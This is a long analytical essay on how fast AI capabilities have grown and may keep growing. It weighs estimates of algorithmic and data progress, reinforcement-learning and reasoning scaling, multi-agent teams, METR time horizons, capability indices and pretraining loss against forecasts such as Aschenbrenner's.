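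That last figure is a misleading measure of the world's frontier, because the first top model in the dataset was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out after GPT-4. Even if compute had grown a hundredfold instead, it would still have mattered more than shared methods. Mertens and colleagues conclude that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute can't keep growing at its past rate.

### How much of it is data?

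Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI gives a best guess that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimate covers all of training, including reinforcement learning, and counts better data as well as better algorithms. Ho finds such a rate hard to reconcile with how models are built. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient, though the two designs are not very different.

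Gains that grow with scale explain part of this, and better training data may explain more. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that labs have replaced raw web text with carefully filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, which they presumably wouldn't do if it made little difference.

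Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly by training small models, with up to 10^19 FLOP, on combinations of one published training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Switching from the oldest dataset to the newest raised scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to 3.7 times the compute. Switching both was equivalent to about 15 times the compute over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times, so these gains overlap too.

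Experiments on small models may overstate the value of clean data, because small models have little room to store junk. Large models can absorb much messier text, and strict filtering leaves them less text to train on. Small experiments also miss the main benefit of some better training recipes, which is to stop very large training runs from failing. The gains from filtering are limited too, because most of the datasets were selected from Common Crawl, which has a finite supply of better text to find.

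In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) is more sceptical about algorithms. He thinks that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Much of the other work fits training to particular chips, and its gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit.

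Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 seven years later at about a 600th of the cost. He roughly divides the 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the chips and 8-fold from better data. Because he guessed these factors and chose them so that their product would be 600, they show only that his view is possible.

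The estimates are easier to compare by what they measure.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach, speedrun | 1.6-fold | Methods only, with the model size and text fixed |
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | Methods and data, in small training runs |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Methods compared with an LSTM, as compute grows |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | Methods and data in pretraining, as compute grows |
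| Epoch AI's review | 10-fold | All of training, including better data |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Reaching an ability that another model already has |

The choice of estimate matters a lot for Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected algorithms to add about two orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and 2027. Over four years, they would add 0.8 at 1.6-fold a year and four at tenfold a year. The higher figure includes some gains that he counts separately as unhobbling, so using it in his total would count them twice. The lower one leaves out better data and everything after pretraining. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's base models hardly improved at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and training after pretraining, which most of these estimates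 barely cover.

### Why ideas need more and more effort

Economists have a simple equation for whether discoveries can keep up their pace. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) traces it to work by Jones in 1995. With new meanings for the letters, it is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^l

Here A is the efficiency of the best methods, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and E is research effort. The exponent l measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If l is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output, perhaps because some try the same things. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^l / A^b. When b is above zero, each gain in efficiency makes the next 10% gain harder, so effort has to grow to keep the percentage growth rate constant.

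Suppose b and l are both 1, and efficiency is tripling each year. Effort must also triple each year to sustain that rate. If effort stops growing, researchers add the same amount of efficiency each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Efficiency rises 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.2-fold in the fifth. After ten years it is 12 times its starting level, compared with 59,000 times if effort had kept tripling.

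METR, which interviewed two of the speedrun's most active contributors, estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. This is an average, so it doesn't show whether each gain is taking more work over time.

The ratio l/b is called the return to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Estimates for AI fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. Effort is also hard to measure, because it includes both researchers' work and the compute they use for experiments.

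Gains that grow with scale make the ratio even harder to interpret. If efficiency rose partly because labs trained larger Transformers, the usual calculation attributes to research some gains that came from added hardware. The true return on research would then be lower than calculated, which matters a great deal for forecasts in which AI systems take over the research.

### When compute slows, so do algorithms

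Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips only if they keep improving without more compute, and the evidence so far suggests that their progress depends on compute in several ways. Labs get more out of existing inventions in larger training runs. Researchers also need compute for routine experiments and for large tests to recognise the best new ideas, since an idea like the Transformer can look ordinary in a small run. The Chinchilla correction probably came late because the mistake mattered little until training runs were huge, and finding it took many expensive runs.

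To see how the slowdowns combine, suppose a lab splits its research spending evenly between people and experiments, the return to research is 1, and the number of researchers grows 1.5-fold a year. While compute grows fourfold a year, research effort grows about 2.4-fold (the square root of 4 × 1.5), and so does efficiency. If growth in compute falls to 1.5-fold, growth in efficiency also falls to 1.5-fold. Growth in effective compute then falls from nearly tenfold a year to 2.25-fold. If algorithms had kept improving at their old pace, it would have fallen only to 3.7-fold. Measured in OOMs a year, growth slows by a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.8.

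Aschenbrenner's "slow slog" would therefore be slower than in a forecast where compute levels off but algorithms keep improving threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that limits on chips or energy could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Forethought points out that dependence on scale could also help progress, because each new level of compute may make new kinds of improvement possible, and those found at 10^27 FLOP might be more valuable than those found at 10^22. Future progress could then be faster or slower than the past rate suggests. But labs have to reach the new level of compute to find out, so this is a reason for hope mainly while compute keeps growing.

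The best reason to expect algorithms to keep improving is that some gains seem to need little extra training compute. Ho notes in the Epoch AI review that abilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Reinforcement learning may have contributed too, but labs haven't published enough about its compute use to establish a trend. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce what it did.

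## How far can reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agents go?

Some of the changes that Aschenbrenner called unhobbling are single steps, such as giving a model a web browser. Others are inputs that labs can keep increasing: the compute for reinforcement learning (RL), the length of a model's reasoning and the number of copies working on a problem. These inputs started from almost nothing, so for a while labs could increase them much faster than they could buy chips.

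### Learning from checkable problems

Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program checked the final answers. Training then made solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose four of the 16 solutions are right. The average score is 0.25, so training makes each right solution more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of 0.25, before some rescaling. If all 16 are wrong, none of them differs from the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is under 2%. This is probably why the method didn't seem to work before 2023, because models' chains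 of reasoning then usually went wrong long before the answer.

In reinforcement learning (RL), nobody has to teach the model tactics. DeepSeek's model learned by itself to check its work, go back after a mistake and consider several hypotheses. But a model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining it learns from every token, while in RL a solution of several thousand tokens may receive a single score. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of compute as pretraining does. Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture* notes that the score may depend only on the final answer, although the useful behaviour is spread over many steps, and that a longer chain of reasoning can also waste compute or rationalise a wrong answer.

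### Cheap growth until RL is half the total

That inefficiency hardly mattered while RL used only a tiny share of training compute. If RL uses 1%, a lab can increase RL compute fiftyfold just by raising that share to half. After that, the share can double only once more, like AI's share of advanced chip production.

Labs can also add RL to a fixed amount of pretraining. The table shows how each tenfold increase in RL changes the total cost.

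| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

The first hundredfold increase doubles the bill, and the second multiplies it by about 50.

Labs quickly scaled RL past the point where it was a small part of the cost of training. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on RL for its R1 model. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. By October 2026 RL made up most of training compute, according to 80,000 Hours. If its share rose from 1% to 50% in two years while total training compute quadrupled each year, RL compute grew 800-fold, or 28-fold a year. Now that RL is most of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total does,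 which is fourfold a year, or less if chips become scarce.

### Trading training for thinking

RL also made long reasoning useful. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could think productively for about a minute, while o1 could write around 10,000 useful tokens, roughly what a person could produce in an hour. Ord calculates that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. Most of their improvement came from writing chains of thought about 30 times longer.

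*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the cleanest measurement of how much extra thinking can make up for less training. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. The networks learned by playing against themselves, using a search through possible moves to improve on their initial choices of move. Jones then varied the size of the search during play, from one position to 512. A network with a tenth as much training needed about 15 times as much search to play equally well.

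This surprised Jones, who had expected thinking to take much less compute than training. He settled on the explanation that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

Aschenbrenner suggested that four orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra thinking could be worth about three of training. When *Situational Awareness* was published in 2024, models could use a few hundred tokens of reasoning coherently. In a passage quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he described a "test-time compute overhang" and asked what would happen if a model could use millions of tokens.

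Jones's experiments covered less than three orders of magnitude of search, so the prediction extrapolated beyond the tested range even for Hex. Each network's strength also levelled off as its search grew. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* explains why thinking usually has steeply diminishing returns. If every step of a plan has ten plausible continuations, looking one step further takes ten times the compute. A model whose judgement narrows these to three can look about two steps further for the same tenfold increase. Better training therefore makes extra thinking more valuable, though each further step still multiplies the compute needed.

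### Ord's comparison

In October 2025 Ord tried to work out how much more progress labs could get from RL. He began with two charts that OpenAI had published of o1's accuracy on AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students. Both charts plotted accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with about 100 times more compute for reasoning, and from about 33% to 66% with about 100 times more compute for RL training. The RL line was about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take about 10,000 times more compute.

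A chart from the launch of o3 fitted this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as RL training increased 10,000-fold. Ord also reasoned that if each new model had ten times as much RL training as the last, the older model should need about three times as many tokens to match it. OpenAI's charts comparing o1 with o3, and o3 with GPT-5, showed roughly that ratio.

Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Ord assumed that matching such a jump took about 1,000 times more thinking, and that RL needed twice as many orders of magnitude, or a millionfold increase. He estimated that labs had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. A second millionfold increase would cost a million times as much. For xAI, it would mean replacing every chip in the data centre that trained Grok 4 with five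 data centres of its size and using five years' worth of the world's electricity.

The two-to-one ratio is a reasonable reading of those charts, but it is weak evidence. The charts come from one company and cover one school exam, and OpenAI removed the compute figures from the o1 charts. OpenAI hasn't said how much RL GPT-5 used, so the comparison with GPT-5 can't confirm much. Each chart also varies only one input. If RL improves a model's judgement about which ideas to pursue, it may also make the line for longer reasoning steeper, and comparing the two slopes would not show that.

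The millionfold figure is much less certain, because it doubles any error in the exponent. At Jones's rate, a hundredfold increase in training is equivalent to 225 times more thinking rather than 1,000 times, which implies only about 50,000 times more RL. An Epoch AI estimate in Todd's notes, that 100,000 times more thinking is equivalent to 1,000 times more training, would imply almost 5 million times more RL.

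Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in RL beyond GPT-5, after which he expected progress to depend mostly on longer thinking. Progress didn't slow, at least in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated even the hardest tier in September 2026. Ord's exchange rate could still be right, because labs were also using better training problems, larger base models and much more thinking, but his calculation was a poor guide to how soon progress would slow.

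### What long reasoning costs

In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that, under the standard equations, a smoothly moving fluid can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, using roughly 130 billion output tokens. Todd equates 100 billion tokens to about a thousand years of human thinking.

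The total is about 13 million tokens per agent, so models can now use the millions of tokens that Aschenbrenner imagined. Nobody has trained the larger model needed to tell whether this helps as much as three orders of magnitude more training.

OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes run in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If it was $5 million, OpenAI could have spent 10,000 times more on this one problem before using up the money it committed to spending on compute for 2026. The company also used about 170 billion tokens on other problems. Those runs solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, but OpenAI moved agents off the other Millennium Prize problems when Navier–Stokes looked more promising.

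Labs have much less room to lengthen reasoning in everyday use. A lab pays to train a model once, but it pays for reasoning every time someone asks a question. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so making the models reason ten times longer for everyone would have required 5.5 times as much compute in total. Many answers aren't worth the extra compute. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a person could be paid less than $5 to solve a puzzle that an early version of o3 had used a huge amount of compute to solve.

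Long thinking makes more sense when an answer is valuable and many people can reuse it, as with a proof or a new drug. Todd suggests that someone could pay 100,000 times the usual price to get an ability about two years early. A lab can also keep some of the benefit by training its next model to give the long-thinking model's answers immediately, then letting the new model think for longer. The Hex players improved in a similar way. As with other synthetic data, the lab needs a reliable way to check the answers.

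All this makes a single benchmark score hard to interpret. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposes publishing curves of performance against compute instead. Brown works at OpenAI, where he helped develop reasoning models and teams of agents.

### Agents and long tasks

The basic agent loop is a one-time addition, but the amount of practice an agent gets can keep growing. Labs build virtual workplaces and use RL to train agents there on tasks that a program can check. Todd counts better practice environments as a major source of recent progress. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was terrible at Pokémon. The company's Fable 5 has since finished a Pokémon game in 50 hours, about as well as a person, using only the images on the screen.

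This kind of training takes a lot of compute when tasks are long. If one attempt takes ten hours, 16 attempts take 160 agent-hours and may yield just 16 scores. METR finds that the length of task AI can complete has recently doubled every four months, or grown eightfold a year. If the compute needed per attempt rises in proportion and total RL compute grows only fourfold a year, labs can run half as many attempts at the longest tasks each year as they did the year before.

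This would matter less if agents learned most of what they need from shorter tasks. A programmer who has finished many month-long projects doesn't have to learn a year-long one from scratch, and some forecasters expect the same of AI. Mathematics is some evidence for this view, since no lab could have trained a model on thousands of Millennium Prize problems. But a proof has a definite end and a perfect way to check it, and most year-long projects have neither.

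### Many agents at once

A model has to generate a single chain of reasoning one token at a time, so a very long chain takes a long time however many chips a lab owns. According to Brown's Stanford slides, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and OpenAI's model for the 2025 maths olympiad for hours. Running many copies at once saves time, but any other benefit depends on how the lab combines their work.

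The simplest method is to have the copies vote. On a set of competition maths problems, this raised the score of Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the slides show that the gains stop before 100 copies, because voting can't help when the most common answer is wrong. With a reliable checker, one correct answer is enough. If the attempts are independent and each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 100 copies have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. If each copy has a 0.01% chance, it takes 10,000 copies to reach 63%. Ten times as many copies can therefore solve problems that each copy is ten times less likely to solve.

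Agents working together often aren't independent. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that the benefit of adding identical agents quickly fell toward zero because they kept repeating the same information. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate from a small trial whether more agents will add anything new or whether the team's performance has a hard ceiling.

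The futurist Ramez Naam argued from results like these in October 2026 that parallel agents help solve many problems quickly but do little to help AI solve harder problems. Doubling output would take four times as many agents if output grew with the square root of their number, and 1,024 times as many if it grew with the tenth root. Naam thinks the best evidence on large teams shows even slower growth, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same fixed amount or less. He therefore doubts that even a billion copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he wishes there were more data.

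Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support him. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that most of the improvement came from increasing the team from one agent to ten. A team of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up given more time.

Researchers at Google and MIT ran 180 experiments in which single agents and teams had the same token budget. The effect of using a team ranged from an 81% gain on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, to a 70% loss on planning in Minecraft, where each action changes what the player can do next, according to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*. Extra agents rarely helped once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. Stanford researchers found that a single agent nearly always did at least as well as a team given the same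 compute, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. Teams did better in some cases, such as when the input was badly corrupted, because they filtered it better.

Communication between agents can use a large share of the tokens. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), token use grew with the square of the number of agents, so ten times as many agents would need about 100 times as many tokens. As agents were added, performance rose at first and then fell.

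The best reason to doubt that these results will last is that most of the experiments used models that had learned to work alone. Brown has said that messages from other agents used to disrupt a model's work, and that OpenAI now trains some models in environments where they can message each other and work toward a shared goal. During the Navier–Stokes run, each agent sent only about 270 messages, or three an hour, so agents trained this way don't need to spend most of their time messaging each other.

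Two later experiments also count against Naam. *Tre agenti Claude sullo stesso codice* (Bai, 2026) reports that 45 coordinated agents at Anthropic found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while identical agents working separately found 21. Understanding AI describes a September paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams outscored single agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agent had plenty of time, and finished one task that the single agent never did. But finding many flaws is different from solving one very hard problem, and in another Anthropic experiment several teams spent twelve hours building a text-based game and produced nothing usable.

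The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence for large teams than you would expect from the number of agents. Brown gave most of the credit to the strength of the underlying model and less than 10% to teamwork. He said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't paid for a second run to find out. Nearly 100 agents had earlier solved the related problem without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff also chose which problem to concentrate on, gave the agents that solution and used another AI system to pass the best ideas between groups.

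A team's gain in speed is easier to estimate. Ord estimates that a team of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents works faster than a single agent by a factor equal to the number of agents raised to a power of 0.5 to 0.7. This exponent is about the same as economists' estimates for human teams. The table compares Ord's estimate with Amdahl's law, which assumes that part of a job has to happen in sequence. If that part takes 10% of a single agent's time, no team can be more than ten times as fast as that agent. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that small teams roughly followed this law, though the results depended on the model.

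| Agents | Speed-up with exponent 0.5 | Speed-up with exponent 0.7 | Speed-up if 10% of the job is sequential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 10 |

On Ord's figures, 10,000 agents could do in a week what would take one agent between two and twelve years. In practice that is close to a new ability, because nobody would wait twelve years for an answer. The limits on parallel work can also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts should account for how quickly technology improves our ability to use more research effort at once. Naam is probably right that more copies of a fixed model soon stop helping on a single hard problem, but he has less reason to expect the same limits for models that labs train to work in teams.

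### Does a new driver appear every year or two?

Todd observes that whenever one source of progress seemed about to run out, another took over. The four recent sources he lists are larger pretraining runs, RL for reasoning, longer thinking and agents. He says this has happened every one or two years, and he expects it to continue while compute and research talent keep growing, because researchers who notice diminishing returns look for something else.

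The end of 2024 is his best example. News reports said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all having trouble with their next models, and many people in the industry decided that scaling up models was finished. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor called this conclusion premature and predicted that longer reasoning would bring rapid short-term gains, spread unevenly across subjects. They were right about those gains, which were largest in mathematics and coding.

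Still, the count depends on what qualifies as a driver. Longer thinking and RL for reasoning arrived together in o1, and agents improved largely through more of the same RL, so the three could count as one driver. Drivers are also easy to pick out afterwards, because people forget the ideas that didn't work.

On a generous count, three drivers of progress arrived between 2022 and 2026: training on human feedback, reasoning and agents. That is too few to estimate precisely how often new ones arrive. If they arrive at random times, three in five years is statistically compatible with an average rate anywhere from one every seven months to one every eight years. Large teams of agents may be a fourth, but it is too early to tell.

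According to a post on the AI newsletter Interconnects, the next advance will probably not be as easy to exploit as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because it "doesn't have a simple scale to jump to". Labs could immediately scale those two up a thousandfold, but teaching a model to keep learning from experience, for example, may first require a new idea.

If such an idea does come, it may have its own share effect. The compute used for a method can grow fiftyfold if its share of training compute rises from 1% to half, even if the total never increases. If the share stayed fixed and total compute grew by only 50% a year, the same growth would take almost ten years.

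## Has progress slowed or sped up since 2024?

On most measures that cover the whole period, AI has improved faster since 2024 than before. At the end of 2024, many people in the industry expected progress to slow because of news about three large models that almost nobody outside the labs had used.

### The large models of late 2024

The Information reported that OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, code-named Orion, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations and that Anthropic had delayed its largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, similarly noted that for a year the leading labs had released surprisingly strong small and mid-sized models, but no large model that was dramatically better.

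Many people inferred that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote instead that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed as well as the scaling laws predicted, but that Anthropic kept it in-house to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to evaluate Sonnet's answers. Prices make this plausible. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Sonnet. A lab that can move most of a large model's ability into one that costs a fifth as much has little reason to sell the large one.

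OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in early 2025, to a lukewarm reception. OpenAI's reasoning models had already raised benchmark scores by more than GPT-4.5 did, through reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

Opinion about AI progress kept swinging anyway. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Rob Wiblin recalls that GPT-5 was exactly on trend in 2025 but the public saw it as a flop. In October that year, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. At that point, Wiblin had just finished a video on why experts expected AGI later than before.

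### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put models from different years on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark is both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for recent models, so METR combined three. The tasks take a software developer anywhere from a second to a full working day or longer. For each model, METR fits a curve of the chance of success against the time human experts need. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. In January 2026, METR went from 14 to 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

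Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the 50% horizons of some leading models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR usually says that the horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. The last figure in the table is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee therefore thought that the apparent speed-up in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. The evidence for the longer speed-up is stronger. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months after o1, it would have reached only 2 hours 40 minutes by February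 2026, and the interval's lower bound of 5 hours is almost twice that.

The size of the speed-up is less clear. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four makes progress 75% faster, but Epoch AI estimates a 40% speed-up, starting in October 2024.

By September 2026, the best models' 50% horizons were past 16 hours, but METR can't say how far past because it has run out of long enough tasks. The 80% horizon of about three hours matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, and he considers unreliability the main weakness of these systems. He also pointed out that nobody had published horizons at 95% or 99%.

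A rough calculation supports him. If the curve has the standard logistic shape, horizons of 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80% imply about 27 minutes at 95% and under four minutes at 99%. METR's estimates are most precise near the middle of the curve, so the 99% figure could easily be wrong by a large factor. But if the whole curve keeps moving at the present rate, the need for reliability only causes a delay. The 99% horizon would grow from four minutes to 16 hours in eight doublings, which would take a little under three years.

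That assumes the failures are spread fairly evenly, and they aren't. Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb that, at the 50% horizon, a model always succeeds at about a third of tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. More attempts help only with the middle group. He adds that METR's human experts are new to the code they work on. Someone who works on that code every day might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time, which would make the AI's horizon on that work look much shorter.

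In January 2026 Wiblin suspected that the trend towards longer horizons came from labs spending ever more on models' thinking, and that AI would eventually cost more than the people it replaced. He withdrew most of this after Redwood Research, an AI safety group, analysed METR's data and found that a successful AI run still cost around 3% as much as human work, even as the tasks grew longer. He thinks this leaves room for another one-time gain, because users could spend about 30 times more on thinking before AI cost as much as a person.

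### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks cover only software, machine learning and security, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from about 40 benchmarks in many fields. The ECI assumes that each model has a single underlying ability and each benchmark a difficulty. It also assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises with its ability along an S-shaped curve, reaching about half marks when ability equals difficulty. Fitting all the scores at once gives an ability estimate for every model, even if no two models were tested on the same set of benchmarks.

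The index has risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has increased by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A second analysis, which looked for the date when the overall trend changed, found that growth in the best score nearly doubled in April 2024. That is a few months before the first reasoning models, so either the estimated date is slightly off or something else had already begun to raise scores faster.

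Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which gives similar scores to the models on both lists. With Claude Mythos, announced in 2026, the AECI rose as much in three months as it had previously risen in six. Wiblin notes that it rose at the old rate again over the next two months. He concluded that Mythos was probably a single jump from training a much larger model.

METR staff later spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic's research, including scores for models the company hadn't released. They estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi explains that the public models alone fit Wiblin's account of a single jump at Mythos, but including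 the unreleased models makes it look like a lasting speedup.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this second speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

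### Does pretraining still pay?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code that the models hadn't trained on. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

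That ratio calls for caution because only a handful of the 13 models came out after February 2026 and, as OpenAI acknowledges, the test sample is small. Zvi also passes on a concern that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. If each newer token holds more text, it is harder to predict, and the figures would hide some progress in 2023 and 2024. That would make the early line too flat, but it couldn't explain a sharp fall two years later. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on the same test with the same tokens, so OpenAI isn't the only company with a score well below GPT-4's.

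Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit on AI development, because RL can make a model much more capable without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures, which illustrate the difference between loss and capability.

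| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

These numbers also help settle the argument in late 2024 over whether larger pretraining runs had stopped working. They were still working, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the old pace of 6 points a year. But o1 gained one and a half times as much over GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of such models. OpenAI's disappointment with Orion (GPT-4.5) makes sense in comparison with o1's larger gain at a much smaller added cost.

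The same thing happened at Anthropic, where the 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. That fits SemiAnalysis's account of a large model teaching a smaller one, though better RL alone could also explain it.

Mythos is the best sign that making models larger is again producing big improvements. It is rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as the Opus models before it. If its size explains the jump in capability, Wiblin expects a similar jump every year or two, whenever labs have enough new chips to train a model larger than any before it from scratch, with slower progress in between. Someone who looked only at the months between two such training runs could mistake the slower progress for a plateau.

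### Mathematics

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. It was a general language model working without mathematical software. It listed ways to disprove the conjecture, ruled out all but the last and pursued that one. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so few were trying to refute it. The proof also needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics and a lot of tedious work, and one mathematician had begun the same approach but given up.

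This didn't change Wiblin's forecast. He expected AI to be good at mathematics, where a computer can check the work, and was a little surprised in July that it hadn't achieved more.

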